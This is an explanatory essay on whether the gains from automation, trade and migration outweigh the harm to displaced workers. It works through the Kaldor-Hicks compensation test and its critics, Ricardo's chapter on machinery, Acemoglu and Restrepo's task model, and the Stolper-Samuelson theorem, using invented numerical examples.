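# Do the gains from automation and trade outweigh the harm to displaced workers, and does the same argument hold for migration?

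## The standard argument and its four premises

Machines, imports and migrants can each take over work that people in a country already do. Those people may lose their jobs, or keep them but earn less for their skills. Economists call this displacement. The standard argument, which many economists accept, is that governments should allow such changes because other people gain more than the displaced workers lose. The winners could then compensate the losers in full, and everyone could end up better off.

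Economists make this argument most often about trade. Stefanie Stantcheva, a Harvard economist who surveys public attitudes to trade, says economists commonly think the overall gains are large enough that "losers can be compensated". The think tank CEPR (2018) gives the example of a country that cuts a 20 percent tariff on cars to zero. The car industry then employs fewer people. Those who leave generally earn less in their new jobs, and those who stay also earn less. Supporters of free trade do not dispute these losses, but they argue that the rest of the country gains more than these workers lose.

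### One example, run three times

Suppose 1,000 factory workers lose their jobs and find new ones that pay $10,000 a year less, for a total loss of $10 million a year. The product now costs less to make, so buyers pay lower prices and the factory's owners earn higher profits. Buyers and owners together gain $15 million a year. The aggregate gain, which is total money gains minus total money losses, is $5 million a year.

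The cause could be a machine that does the work of 1,000 people, a foreign supplier who sells the same product for less, or a group of migrants who take the jobs at a lower wage. The figures are invented, and real ones may well differ between the three causes. But if the workers' loss and the winners' gain don't vary with the cause, neither does the net result.

| Cause | The 1,000 workers | Buyers and owners | Aggregate gain | Who is missing from the sum |
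|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine | −$10 million | +$15 million | +$5 million | Nobody: a machine has no income of its own |
| An import | −$10 million | +$15 million | +$5 million | The foreign workers who make the product |
| Migrants | −$10 million | +$15 million | +$5 million | The migrants |

The sums cover only people already living in the country, whom the migration literature calls natives. The last column is a reminder that this limit is a choice.

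In this example, $10 million of the winners' $15 million gain is money that used to go to the workers, and only $5 million adds to the country's total income.

The workers' loss is a pecuniary externality, a harm that reaches them only through prices, because the market now pays less for their work. A shop that loses customers to a cheaper rival suffers the same kind of loss. Economists who add up gains and losses treat the lower wage as a transfer, since the employer or the customer saves what the worker loses. They treat soot from a chimney that dirties a neighbour's washing as waste, because nobody gains what the neighbour loses.

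A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The example as it stands is not one, because a thousand workers are worse off. It would become one if the winners paid those workers enough to cover their losses. If buyers and owners paid them $12 million a year, each worker would end up $2,000 a year ahead of the old wage, and the winners would still keep $3 million of their gains.

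### Sumner's factory and Ingram's port

The economist Scott Sumner compared automation with imports in a December 2016 essay for Econlib, an economics website. In his example, an air-conditioner factory in Indiana employs 2,000 people. The company can move 1,000 of the jobs to Mexico and import much of the output, or it can automate so that 1,000 people make what 2,000 made before.

If the company moves production abroad, Sumner argues, the extra imports tend to lower the value of the dollar, which helps American exporters. Perhaps 200 new jobs appear in export industries and another 800 in areas such as home building, restaurants and health care. If the company automates instead, perhaps 200 new jobs appear in making robots and other equipment, and 800 elsewhere. Robot-making could not absorb all 1,000 workers, because then the robots would save no labour and the company would have no reason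 to buy them. Sumner calls the two sets of effects "essentially identical".

The numbers are illustrative and depend on the central bank not letting total spending collapse. Sumner also accepts that the new jobs may not go to the people who lost the old ones, but replies that the same is true of automation. That is a good reason to treat trade and automation alike, but it isn't evidence that either leaves the country better off, since a critic could accept the comparison and object to both.

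One reader of the essay wrote that a worker who could hire somebody in Mexico to do their job for half the pay and then take a second job would be delighted. Workers do not own their jobs, however, so the saving goes to other people. Another reader argued that moving a job abroad raises a question of fairness that a new machine does not, because the company takes work from one person and gives it to another whose wage is set in a different market. Sumner replied that people who see trade and automation as different have the facts wrong. The reader answered, reasonably, that a sense of fairness is not a mistake about facts.

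An older comparison comes from James Ingram's 1983 textbook on international trade. The trade economist Paul Krugman retold it for teachers in *What Do Undergrads Need To Know About Trade?* An entrepreneur announces a secret technology that turns American wheat and lumber into cheap, good consumer products. Some competitors suffer, but the public accepts this as part of progress. Then a reporter discovers that the entrepreneur has been shipping the wheat and lumber to Asia and buying the products there, and the public denounces the entrepreneur as a fraud who destroys American jobs. In Steven Landsburg's version, which Kimball (2015) reproduces, a factory by the sea turns grain into cars, until someone reveals that the building is hollow and its back wall opens onto a shipping dock. The parable still appears in a 2025 textbook by Menzie Chinn and Douglas Irwin, which the economics blogger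 DBx (2026) quotes.

The products, prices and lost jobs are the same the day after the report as the day before. Krugman concludes that trade is a kind of production process that transforms exports into imports. This conclusion holds for anyone who judges the factory by its effects on the home country's income. Someone who also cares how the cars were made, or by whom, can change their mind about the factory without contradicting themselves.

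Neither comparison includes a migrant, so suppose the reporter finds workers from abroad in the hollow building. The cars and their prices are again unchanged. But unlike a cargo of wheat, the workers live in the town, pay taxes there and send their children to its schools.

### The Luddites and Ricardo

English textile workers fought displacement long before economists settled on how to answer the problem. The Luddites, named after a mythical leader, Ned Ludd, protested against employers who used new machines to replace skilled workers and drive down wages. The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* traces the movement from Nottinghamshire in 1811 to Yorkshire and Lancashire in 1812. The Luddites petitioned and wrote to officials as well as breaking machines. The government sent troops and made machine breaking a capital crime, and in January 1813 the authorities at York hanged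 17 men.

Educated opinion mostly held that the Luddites misunderstood their own interests. In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, David Ricardo writes that he once agreed. He had reasoned that if a machine quadrupled the output of stockings and demand only doubled, some stocking makers would lose their jobs. But the capital that had employed them would still exist, and its owner would use it to hire them for other work. Wages would not fall, goods would be cheaper, and every class would gain after some inconvenience. Ricardo added a chapter called "On Machinery" to the third edition in 1821, withdrawing the part of this view that concerned workers.

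The chapter rests on an example in which a capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and equipment and £13,000 pays wages. The workers produce food and other necessaries worth £15,000 a year, which replaces the wages and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year the capitalist sets half the workers to building a machine. The other half produce only £7,500 of necessaries. After taking the usual £2,000 for personal spending, the capitalist has £5,500 left for next year's wages.

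| | Before the machine | Year of building | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Total output | £15,000 | £15,000, half of it the machine | £7,500 |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

The capitalist is no poorer, and may be richer, since the £2,000 profit buys more once goods are cheaper. The workers have lost £7,500 in wages. The standard argument fails at the start here, because the capitalist could hand over the entire profit and still not cover their loss. Ricardo's general point was that profits and rents can hold steady or rise while the total output that supports the workers shrinks. He wrote that the workers' belief that machines often harm them "is not founded on prejudice and error".

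Ricardo claimed that this could happen, and added that if a machine raises output enough to keep the total from falling, all classes gain. He thought that new machines usually arrive gradually and that the savings they make possible would soon restore the demand for labour. He also opposed discouraging machinery, because capital would otherwise go abroad and employ nobody at home. Nassau Senior replied in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830) that machinery could lower general wages in only two cases. One was Ricardo's, where workers build the machine instead of producing goods for workers. The other was a machine that uses up more of the goods workers consume than it produces. Ricardo had given a similar example of a farmer who feeds horses with what used to feed men.

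Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, think Ricardo probably changed his mind because of the collapse of handloom weaving, the home-based trade of turning cotton yarn into cloth, though the cause is uncertain. The trade's history also illustrates the difference between complements and substitutes, which is central to the whole subject. A complement makes a worker more productive and raises their wage, while a substitute does the worker's job and lowers their wage. Spinning machines were a complement for the weavers, because they produced abundant cheap yarn that made weaving a well-paid trade. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labour in the early 1700s and about 300 hours by 1795. The power loom was a substitute, and weavers' average weekly pay fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, while consumer prices rose slightly over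 roughly the same period.

The power loom probably does not account for the whole fall in handloom weavers' pay. By Acemoglu and Johnson's own figures, Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813 and about 14,000 in 1820, when factories employed some 11,000 weavers. The number of handloom weavers rose from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820. Weaving was easy to learn, and people kept entering it as the pay dropped, so competition among weavers must have caused some of their hardship.

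### The four premises

The standard argument depends on three premises, and a fourth if it is to cover migration.

1. The change raises total income by more than the losers lose.
2. Governments can move the gains to the losers at a tolerable cost.
3. The change is justified if the winners could pay the losers, even if they never do. (The rival view is that it is justified only if they do pay.)
4. The movement of workers is the same kind of change as a machine or an import.

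Economists are nearly unanimous on the first premise when it comes to trade. The Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked a panel of prominent economists whether the long-run gains from freer trade are much larger than any effects on employment. Stantcheva points out that none disagreed. Richard Schmalensee of MIT commented, "If that's not right, almost all of economics is wrong," while Pinelopi Goldberg of Yale asked how long the long run is.

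The panel was nearly as confident about machines in September 2017. In the Kent Clark Center's *Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, thirty-three panelists agreed that the benefits would be large enough to compensate the workers who lose wages, four were uncertain and none disagreed. That poll is old for a question about AI, and the Center's *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* (2026) found more concern about job and wage losses. Almost two-thirds of the panel, weighted by confidence, were uncertain whether AI would substantially raise unemployment within ten years, and about half expected it to reduce the earnings potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers. Neither answer contradicts the first premise, but both suggest that the losses could be larger than the panel had in mind in 2017 and fall on different people.

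The second premise is that the cost of moving money from winners to losers is tolerable. In the worked example, the $12 million from buyers and owners reached the workers at no cost. Real taxes and benefits change how much people work. Robert Shimer of the University of Chicago agreed with the 2017 statement but warned that compensation would further reduce the displaced workers' employment. In the example, the workers need $10 million to make up their loss, and if delivering it costs more than another $5 million, the winners would be better off without the change. Money may also not make up for the whole loss, since people may lose self-esteem along with a good job, as Oliver Hart of Harvard noted in the 2017 poll.

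The third premise is only that the winners could compensate the losers. Judging a change by that standard is called the potential compensation test, or Kaldor-Hicks test. Many who agreed with the 2017 statement were careful to agree only that compensation was possible. David Autor of MIT expected that the losers almost surely would not receive it, and Schmalensee and Christopher Udry also thought it unlikely. When a European panel was given the same question, Richard Portes of London Business School voted to agree, but he objected in Chicago Booth's *If Robots Take Our Jobs, Will They Make It Up to Us?* that what matters is whether the workers will get the money, and that "Experience suggests not." Without payment, the worked example leaves 1,000 people $10,000 a year poorer, and calling that an improvement requires a moral premise that a poll of economists cannot establish.

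Some economists assert the fourth premise outright. Rasmusen (2016), in *If You Support Free Trade, Why Not Free Immigration?*, quotes Benjamin Powell's view that the economic case for free trade in labour and in goods is essentially the same. He also quotes John Cochrane, who asks whether Illinois should keep out workers from Indiana to hold up its own wages. Rasmusen sees two obvious differences. Unlike foreign producers, who stay at home, immigrants pay taxes and use public services, and they affect their neighbours for better or worse.

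The Chicago panel was much more divided on low-skilled immigration than on trade. Chicago Booth reported that slightly more than half agreed that the average US citizen would be better off if more low-skilled foreign workers could enter legally each year, and 28 percent were uncertain. Half agreed that many low-skilled American workers would be substantially worse off unless others compensated them. The results are only loosely comparable with the trade poll, because this question covered only low-skilled workers and only the effect on US citizens. Pete Klenow of Stanford raised the effect on the immigrants themselves in a comment that the Kent Clark Center published with the results: "But the gains to immigrants would be large."

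## What it means for gains to outweigh losses

In the worked example, the winners gain $15 million and the workers lose $10 million. The aggregate gain is $5 million, but different people receive the gains and bear the losses. Economists have argued since the 1930s about what we can conclude from an aggregate gain of this kind.

### The test Kaldor and Hicks proposed

Arthur Pigou and other economists of the early twentieth century thought they could compare one person's satisfaction with another's. They reasoned that an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one, so a tax that moves money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction. Lionel Robbins objected that such comparisons are ethical judgments, as *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* recounts. His objection also applied to trade policy. When Britain repealed the Corn Laws, its tariffs on grain,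 in 1846, people who bought bread gained and landlords lost. If economists could not compare those gains and losses, they could not call even that repeal an improvement.

Nicholas Kaldor argued in 1939 that an economist does not have to show that nobody will suffer, only that the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off. He left it to politics to decide whether landlords hurt by free trade should actually be compensated, and held that in the argument for free trade "the fate of the landlords is wholly irrelevant". Glick and Lozada (2025), in *The Flawed Welfare Foundations of Pro-Free Trade Arguments*, reprint the passage in full and blame it for much of what followed.

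Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, reached the same test differently, starting from Pareto improvements. Any change in prices helps people on one side of a market and hurts people on the other, so no ordinary reform would be a Pareto improvement. He therefore widened the category to include reforms that "allow of compensation being paid, and which will yet show a net advantage". The worked example passes this test even if nobody compensates the workers, although it is then not a Pareto improvement.

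A change can also raise GDP, the market value of what a country produces, without passing the test, because compensation must leave the losers as well off as before, and that may take more than their lost pay. Suppose each of the 1,000 workers would need $16,000 a year to make up for a lower wage, a longer commute and the loss of a job they were proud of. Their total loss is then $16 million, which is more than the winners' gain of $15 million. The change fails the test even though the country's income still rises by $5 million.

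### A change and its undoing can both pass

In 1941, Tibor Scitovsky found a logical flaw in the test. Suppose Ann values a loaf of bread as much as two bottles of wine, and Ben values a bottle of wine as much as two loaves of bread. A change in the economy leaves the two of them with 10 fewer loaves and 10 more bottles in total.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 5 loaves | 15 loaves, 10 bottles |
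| After the change | 10 loaves, 10 bottles | 10 bottles |
| After, if Ann compensates Ben | 10 loaves | 20 bottles |
| Change undone, if Ben compensates Ann | 17 loaves | 3 loaves, 10 bottles |

Ann gains from the change and Ben loses, but the change passes the test because Ann could compensate Ben. She could give him all 10 of her bottles and still have twice as much bread as she started with. Ben would then have 20 bottles, which he prefers to the 15 loaves and 10 bottles he had before.

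Undoing the change also passes the test. Ben would gain from this, and he could give Ann 12 of his 15 loaves. Ann would then have 17 loaves, which she prefers to 10 loaves and 10 bottles, and Ben would still have three loaves more than he had after the change. The test therefore ranks each situation above the other.

Scitovsky's remedy was to approve a change only if it passes the test and its reversal fails. Paul Samuelson thought even this too weak, according to Allan Feldman's entry *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law. Samuelson wanted the new situation to be better for every possible division of income, and he showed that a rise in national income does not establish that. Robin Boadway added in 1974 that summing people's money gains can produce the same contradiction, even when the total quantity of every good stays the same. The sums are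 consistent in special cases, such as when relative prices do not change. Otherwise, Feldman writes, people doing applied work have to "hope that relative price changes are not too large".

*Scitovsky reversals and practical benefit-cost analysis* argues that the reversal should be rare in practice. It cannot happen if people buy more of the goods in question as they get richer and the change does not let the economy produce more of one good but less of another. Ann and Ben's economy fails the second condition because it loses bread and gains wine. A new machine usually meets it because the old production method is still available. This answers the reversal objection to the compensation test for most inventions. Boadway's problem remains for anyone who adds up money gains, however, and it is worst when many prices change at once, as they do when a whole economy opens to trade.

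### When a loser's dollar counts for more

The $5 million gain also depends on counting every dollar equally. Hicks pointed out that equal weights are "just one possible system of weights like the rest", and he saw no scientific reason to choose any of them. An economist who uses a distributional weight makes the choice openly. If a dollar to a displaced worker counts *w* times as much as a dollar to a winner, the net gain is 15 − 10*w* million dollars. This is $3 million at a weight of 1.2 and zero at 1.5. At a weight of 2, there is a net loss of $5 million.

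One common way to choose the weight is to assume that a dollar's value falls in proportion to income, so it is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. A worker earning $40,000 then gets a weight of 1.5 relative to a winner earning $60,000. If the winners earn more than $60,000 on average, the change does more harm than good.

Who gains can matter as much as how much they gain. Suppose buyers earn about as much as the displaced workers, while owners are rich enough that each dollar they gain counts half as much. If buyers get $9 million of the gain and owners get $6 million, the weighted gain is $12 million, which is still more than the workers' loss. If buyers get $3 million and owners get $12 million, the weighted gain is only $9 million, which is less than the workers' loss.

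Weights can also strengthen the case for trade. Landsburg (2016), in *Trading in Fallacies*, imagines Americans who make air conditioners for $30 an hour and lose their jobs to foreigners paid $20. The big winners are Americans who can afford air conditioning for the first time, and he expects most of them to earn less than $20 an hour. The repeal of the Corn Laws, Kaldor's own example, fits this pattern. VoxEU's *The economic consequences of Sir Robert Peel* estimates from a model of the British economy that repeal lowered the welfare of the richest tenth by about 1 to 2 percent and raised everyone else's by about 0.5 percent. Pigou's approach, which gives more weight to poorer people's gains, therefore supports repeal more strongly than Kaldor's does.

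Robbins's objection applies to weights as well, because they compare what money does for different people. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends such comparisons and argues that questions about distribution need them. His position seems more consistent than the alternative, since anyone who adds up unweighted dollars and calls the result an improvement has also compared people, at a weight of one. (Counting migrants at all is a further choice about weights, because leaving them out gives their gains a weight of zero.)

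### Compensation that nobody pays

Compensation does not help displaced workers if the winners could pay it but do not. Glick and Lozada argue that Kaldor's reasoning has the form "if A + B is good, then A is good", where A is free trade and B is paying the losers. In their comparison, taking a car from a dealer and paying for it is a good exchange, but that does not make it good to take the car without paying.

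Friedman argues in *The Need for Interpersonal Utility in Economics* that because nobody makes the payments, some people gain and others lose, and calling the result an improvement requires the comparison Kaldor hoped to avoid. Friedman adds that talk of potential payments "just makes the fact less obvious".

Hicks himself eventually gave up on the test. In a 1975 article that Glick and Lozada quote, he wrote that it was "by no means directly apparent" why anyone should be interested in potential welfare. Samuelson, who had used the test in his work on trade, said late in life that there was "great ambiguity" about whether the winners' ability to compensate the losers means anything if they don't do it. Glick and Lozada conclude that economists should report who gains and who loses, and leave the judgment to public debate.

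Their criticism succeeds against anyone who concludes that a change should happen just because the winners could compensate the losers. But Kaldor's test can be read more modestly. Graaff (1989), in *Kaldor on Welfare*, thinks it is best regarded as a test of economic efficiency. A country that passes up a change with a positive aggregate gain gives up something it could have shared, which is a reason in favour of the change. The standard argument needs another premise to show that this reason is sufficient.

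### Whether most people gain over many changes

One candidate for that premise is that losses even out. A person who loses from one change gains from many others, so a country that accepts every change whose total gains exceed its total losses will eventually make nearly everyone better off. In *Harming Irreparably*, DeMartino finds versions of this argument in a 1941 article by Hicks and in later work by several economists. Landsburg argues that if there are many decisions to make, any given person has a "near 100%" chance of doing better under this policy than under any other policy that treats people alike.

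Deirdre McCloskey, whom DeMartino quotes at length, makes the argument from history. She estimates that income has risen from $3 to $137 a day since 1800. She also asks whether anyone would rather be born into a society that banned every innovation that hurt somebody, and few people would. On this view, people hurt by innovation are actually compensated, through a lifetime of cheaper goods and better jobs.

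The worked example shows how much this defence depends on the size of each loss. Suppose a country has 100,000 workers, and one such change happens every year of a 40-year career. Each change costs 1,000 workers $10,000 a year until they retire. The other 99,000 share the $15 million equally, or about $152 a year each. The average worker ends up $41,000 ahead over a career, but individual workers fare very differently.

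| Worker | Total gains | Total losses | Career result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never displaced | $124,000 | $0 | +$124,000 |
| Displaced with 5 years left | $123,000 | $50,000 | +$73,000 |
| Displaced with 30 years left | $120,000 | $300,000 | −$180,000 |
| Displaced with 30 years left and again with 15 | $117,000 | $450,000 | −$333,000 |

Even though every worker faces the same 1 percent risk each year, about a quarter retire worse off than if none of the changes had happened. Smaller losses, quicker recoveries or larger gains would shrink that share. These figures are invented, and the real ones may be better or worse.

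The worker displaced five years before retirement comes out ahead only because of gains from the previous 35 years. From the moment of displacement, that worker loses $50,000 and has time to gain only about $1,500 from later changes. If the changes began recently, as in a sudden wave of automation, the worker has no earlier gains and will see too few later ones to make up the loss.

Repeated losses weaken the defence more. A worker whose skills are easy to replace may lose a job to a machine in one decade and to imports in the next. If the annual risk of displacement is 5 percent instead of 1 percent, the chance of avoiding it for 40 years falls from 67 percent to 13 percent. Mitchell Polinsky's 1972 version of the argument, one of the more careful, assumes that no loss is big enough to bankrupt anyone and that gains and losses fall more or less at random. DeMartino argues that neither assumption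 has held in recent history. In the United States, investors and high earners gained from successive rounds of trade liberalisation and then from financial deregulation and tax changes, while displaced workers generally failed to find equally good pay. Rising inequality has several causes, so this does not prove that the same people lost each time because of trade, but it makes it hard to assume that losses fall at random.

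McCloskey's question also leaves out the option of accepting innovation and paying the people it hurts badly, though she herself mentions a safety net like Norway's. People who did not know whether they would be among the unlucky quarter might well choose this option over the other two, as long as the payments did not cost too much.

### Leaving distribution to the tax system

Another defence is that governments should choose projects and rules for efficiency alone, and use taxes and benefits to correct the distribution of income. Raskolnikov (2020), in *Distributional Arguments, In Reverse*, names the law professors Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell as its leading advocates.

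For example, a tariff on cars protects car workers, including well-paid ones, but does nothing for poor people in other jobs. It also raises car prices for everyone and keeps people building cars at home when the country could get them more cheaply through trade. A tax credit for low earners is based on income and leaves the country free to buy cars wherever they are cheapest. The credit will therefore usually help the poor more for the same cost.

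This is a good argument against using tariffs as a welfare programme. It justifies ignoring losses when approving a change only if taxes and benefits actually adjust. Raskolnikov argues that they have not. Before Congress approved the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993, the Congressional Budget Office reviewed 19 forecasts and expected little effect on most major industries. He writes that over the following two decades, policymakers offered no meaningful transitional help to the workers the agreement affected and did not adapt the safety net for them.

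Income taxes are also an imprecise way to compensate displaced workers. Someone whose income has fallen from $50,000 to $40,000 pays roughly the same tax as someone who has always earned $40,000. The tax system can treat both fairly as low earners and still leave the displaced worker with most of the loss.

Raskolnikov wants governments to help where losses are large and hard to foresee and where people cannot protect themselves privately, rather than compensate for every loss. He would also slow some changes down. When it is unclear which of several rules is most efficient, he would choose the one with the best effects on distribution.

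In 1939, Hicks denied that losers always deserve compensation, but he worried that progress without it had "accumulated a roll of victims" long enough to discredit good policies. He wanted economists to consider each reform "in close conjunction with some measure of compensation", and to subtract any production lost because of the payments before approving the reform. By that standard, a reform with a small aggregate gain could fail once this lost production was subtracted.

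### Whether the losers are owed anything

Donald Boudreaux, an economist at George Mason University, dislikes the compensation test as much as Glick and Lozada do. In a 2024 essay for Econlib, he calls it "sophomoric utilitarianism" because it cannot explain why some people should gain at others' expense. He argues that trade has no losers in the relevant sense. He sees losing a job to imports as a burden of living in a commercial society, much as a mortgage is a burden of owning a home. The worker would be a loser only if their life as a whole would have been better in a country that never traded, which Boudreaux thinks almost never happens. The polio vaccine destroyed jobs in factories that made wheelchairs and leg braces, and nobody says those workers should have been compensated.

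Boudreaux adds, in replies to readers, that workers have no property right in their jobs. This answers Glick and Lozada's comparison with the car dealer, because the dealer owns the car. Boudreaux argues that customers may stop buying whenever they like, so a worker whose customers leave has not been wronged. He also argues that if people know imports threaten an industry, employers there will have to offer higher wages, which pay workers in advance for the risk.

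Landsburg argues this point with a quiz. If a new grocery store takes customers from an old one, must the shoppers compensate the old store's owners? If Landsburg stops going to the barber and cuts his own hair, must he compensate the barber? Should freed slaves have compensated slaveholders? Most people answer no to all three, and Landsburg thinks they should then explain why trade is different.

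Landsburg's quiz shows that hardly anyone believes in compensation for every loss, but people could still deserve it for severe ones. The barber loses one customer, while a displaced worker may lose a large part of a lifetime's income. The slaveholder case is different because, as one reader replied to Landsburg, people usually justify abolition on grounds of freedom, not by adding up gains and losses.

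Boudreaux's comparison with a country that never trades has a similar weakness, because a displaced worker can also compare the present with a country that trades and helps people who lose their jobs. One of his readers joked that being mugged, too, is just part of living in a free society, since a police state would be worse. Boudreaux replied that the victim owned the purse, but another reader had already pointed out that the sensible comparison is with a free society that has better policing. The higher wages compensate only workers who could foresee the risk, and a 20-year-old choosing an occupation has little way of knowing what machines or foreign factories will do 30 years later. Hicks thought foreseeability was probably decisive for ordinary inventions, but he warned that treating it as decisive everywhere would weaken the case for pursuing efficiency by other means.

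DeMartino objects that no amount of money can make up for some losses. The compensation test assumes that for any harm there is a sum that would leave the victim just as well off. He cites Amartya Sen's list of the harms unemployment can cause, which includes psychological damage, illness, a higher risk of death and the breakdown of family life. Neither lower prices at Walmart nor a cheque would undo these. He also imagines a father whose child dies because deregulation has raised the price of a medicine, and asks whether any sum would leave the father just as well off. Courts already recognise that some harms are irreparable, and DeMartino thinks economists should do the same before they recommend a policy.

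If DeMartino is right, the $10 million in the worked example may leave out the worst harm to the workers, and raising the figure would not fix that. But blocking a change can also do irreparable harm. A tariff that saves factory jobs may prevent somebody else's child from getting a cheaper medicine. DeMartino does not claim that economists must never recommend anything harmful. His argument is best read as a reason to count deaths, illness and broken families separately from dollars, whether they result from making a change or blocking it.

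## Whether automation and trade raise total income, and what happens to wages

The first premise, that the total gain is larger than the losses, was true by assumption in the worked example. For real machines and imports, its truth depends on how much they lower costs and on what the displaced workers do next.

### How machines change the demand for workers

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) models production as a set of tasks, whereas many economic models treat new technology as something that makes workers or machines better at everything they already do. Making a shirt, for example, involves designing it, spinning the yarn, weaving, dyeing, accounting and selling. A person or a machine can do each task, and firms choose whichever costs less.

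When a machine can do a task more cheaply than a worker, the firm uses the machine, and its workers have fewer tasks left. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect. It always lowers the industry's labour share, the part of its income that goes to wages.

The switch also lowers costs, so the firm can charge less and sell more. It then needs more people for the tasks machines cannot do. The size of this productivity effect depends on how much money the machine saves.

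Finally, technology can create tasks that people do better than machines, such as designing databases or protecting computers from intruders. This reinstatement effect raises both the labour share and the demand for workers.

All three effects appeared when American farms mechanised. Between about 1850 and 1870, horse-powered reapers and harvesters took over much of the work, and agriculture's labour share fell from 33 to 17 percent. Total demand for labour still rose. Production shifted from farms to factories, which spent a larger share of their income on wages than farms did, and new factory and office jobs raised industry's labour share from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890.

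Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate the same effects for the United States since the Second World War. They cannot observe tasks directly, so they look at each industry's labour share. When it falls by more than changes in wages and capital costs can explain, they count the unexplained part as displacement, and when it rises by more, as reinstatement.

| Effect on total wages per person, per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
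|---|---|---|
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Productivity | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Actual growth in total wages per person | +2.5% | +1.33% |

(The rows do not add up exactly because the table leaves out two small effects.) Until 1987, new tasks made up for those lost to automation. After that they did not, and productivity also grew more slowly. Both changes hurt wages. However, if firms gained market power and kept more of their income as profit, the labour share would fall for a reason unrelated to automation, and this method would wrongly attribute that fall to displacement.

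New work has been plentiful over the long run. About 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940, according to research by Autor and colleagues that *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) summarises. But new work can take a long time to arrive. Titles added during the 1980s accounted for only 3.8 percent of work in 1990, and those added during the 1990s for 11.4 percent in 2000, 23 years after the first mass-market personal computers. An earlier study by Lin, using different lists of jobs, found that the share fell from 8.2 to 4.4 percent between the same two years, so it is unclear whether the share rose or fell. Lin also found that new work clusters in dense cities with many skilled workers, where displaced factory workers may not live.

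### A machine that barely pays for itself

Suppose the 1,000 workers in the worked example earned $50,000 a year and now earn $40,000 in their new jobs. A machine that does one worker's job for $35,000 a year saves $15,000, so replacing all 1,000 workers produces the $15 million gain for buyers and owners. A cheaper or more expensive machine would displace the same 1,000 people, but the country's gain would be very different.

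| Yearly cost of the machine, per worker replaced | Buyers and owners | The 1,000 workers | Aggregate gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | +$30 million | −$10 million | +$20 million |
| $35,000 | +$15 million | −$10 million | +$5 million |
| $39,000 | +$11 million | −$10 million | +$1 million |
| $49,000 | +$1 million | −$10 million | −$9 million |

The firm would buy any of these machines, because they all cost less than the $50,000 wage. But the country gains only if the machine costs less than $40,000, which is what the worker produces in the new job, assuming pay there reflects output. A machine that costs between $40,000 and $50,000 is profitable for the firm but makes the country poorer.

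Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines that barely pay for themselves "so-so technologies". Their 2019 example was automated customer service, which replaced many people and was considered worse by most customers. They argue that such machines threaten wages more than very productive ones do, because the savings are too small to create much demand for other work. In *Automation* (2023), Restrepo adds that savings are largest when the machine is very productive and the skills it replaces are scarce. This may explain why robots seem to have harmed workers less in Germany, Japan and South Korea than in the United States, since ageing populations in those three countries have made production workers scarce.

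The result in the last row of the table is possible only because the old job paid $10,000 more than the workers could earn elsewhere. Economists call this extra pay a rent. It can come from a union contract, a licensing rule or an employer who pays well to keep staff motivated. If workers earned no rents, the firm's saving would equal the country's gain, and any machine that was profitable for the firm would also raise total income.

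Firms gain the most from automating jobs with high rents, so they tend to automate those jobs first. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, find that the American jobs lost to automation between 1980 and 2016 paid about 35 percent more than the workers could earn elsewhere. The cost savings from automation raised total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, by 3 percent over the period. But moving workers into less valuable jobs cancelled 60 to 90 percent of that gain, leaving a net increase of 0.3 to 1.3 percent.

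These figures barely support the first premise. Since the average gain was so small, some automation probably lowered total income. The estimate depends on separating rents from extra pay for skill or unpleasant work, which is hard, though Acemoglu and Restrepo try several methods. They also treat rents as fixed, but if workers accepted lower pay to keep their jobs, firms would have less reason to buy wasteful machines. The figures cover only machines and software that replace workers, so they leave out the gains from other inventions, such as new medicines.

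### When average wages fall

Total wages equal total income multiplied by the labour share, so they fall if income grows too little to make up for a smaller share. Suppose a country's income is $100 billion and workers receive 60 percent of it. If automation lowers their share to 57 percent, income must grow by about 5.3 percent to keep total wages at $60 billion. If it grows by only 1 percent, total wages fall to about $57.6 billion. With the same number of people working, average pay falls by about 4 percent even though the country is richer.

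Herbert Simon gave a reason to think this will not last. As Digitopoly's *An Old Result on Automation and Wages* (2019) recounts, he showed that better technology raises real wages as long as the interest rate stays constant. If firms can keep buying machines at the same price and borrowing at the same rate, competition forces them to pass on their savings, so prices fall relative to wages. Average wages can fall only if the new technology needs so much capital that capital becomes scarce and interest rates rise sharply.

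In Ricardo's example, capital was scarce, and building the machine used up money that would have gone to wages. So a sudden wave of automation could lower average wages until firms have built enough machines, after which wages would recover.

Simon's result is about the average worker, however, and the average can rise even when some workers suffer large losses. Restrepo points out that automation can lower the real wages of the people it displaces if they cannot move to other tasks and the cost savings are modest.

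### Who loses from imports

Trade can also lower the wages of a whole group of workers while raising total income. Wolfgang Stolper and Paul Samuelson proved in 1941 that when imports make a product cheaper, the kind of worker its producers rely on most can end up with lower wages throughout the economy, even after accounting for the product's lower price.

Suppose a bundle of clothing takes three hours of low-skilled work and one hour of high-skilled work, while a piece of software takes one hour of low-skilled work and three of high-skilled work. Both sell for $80, and everyone earns $20 an hour. Imports then push the price of clothing down to $72. Both industries can now break even only if low-skilled workers earn $17 an hour and high-skilled workers earn $21.

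Clothing is now 10 percent cheaper, but low-skilled pay has fallen by 15 percent, so low-skilled workers can afford less clothing and less software. Their pay falls because the shrinking clothing industry lays off mostly low-skilled workers, and the software industry would hire few of them at their old pay. High-skilled workers can afford more of both.

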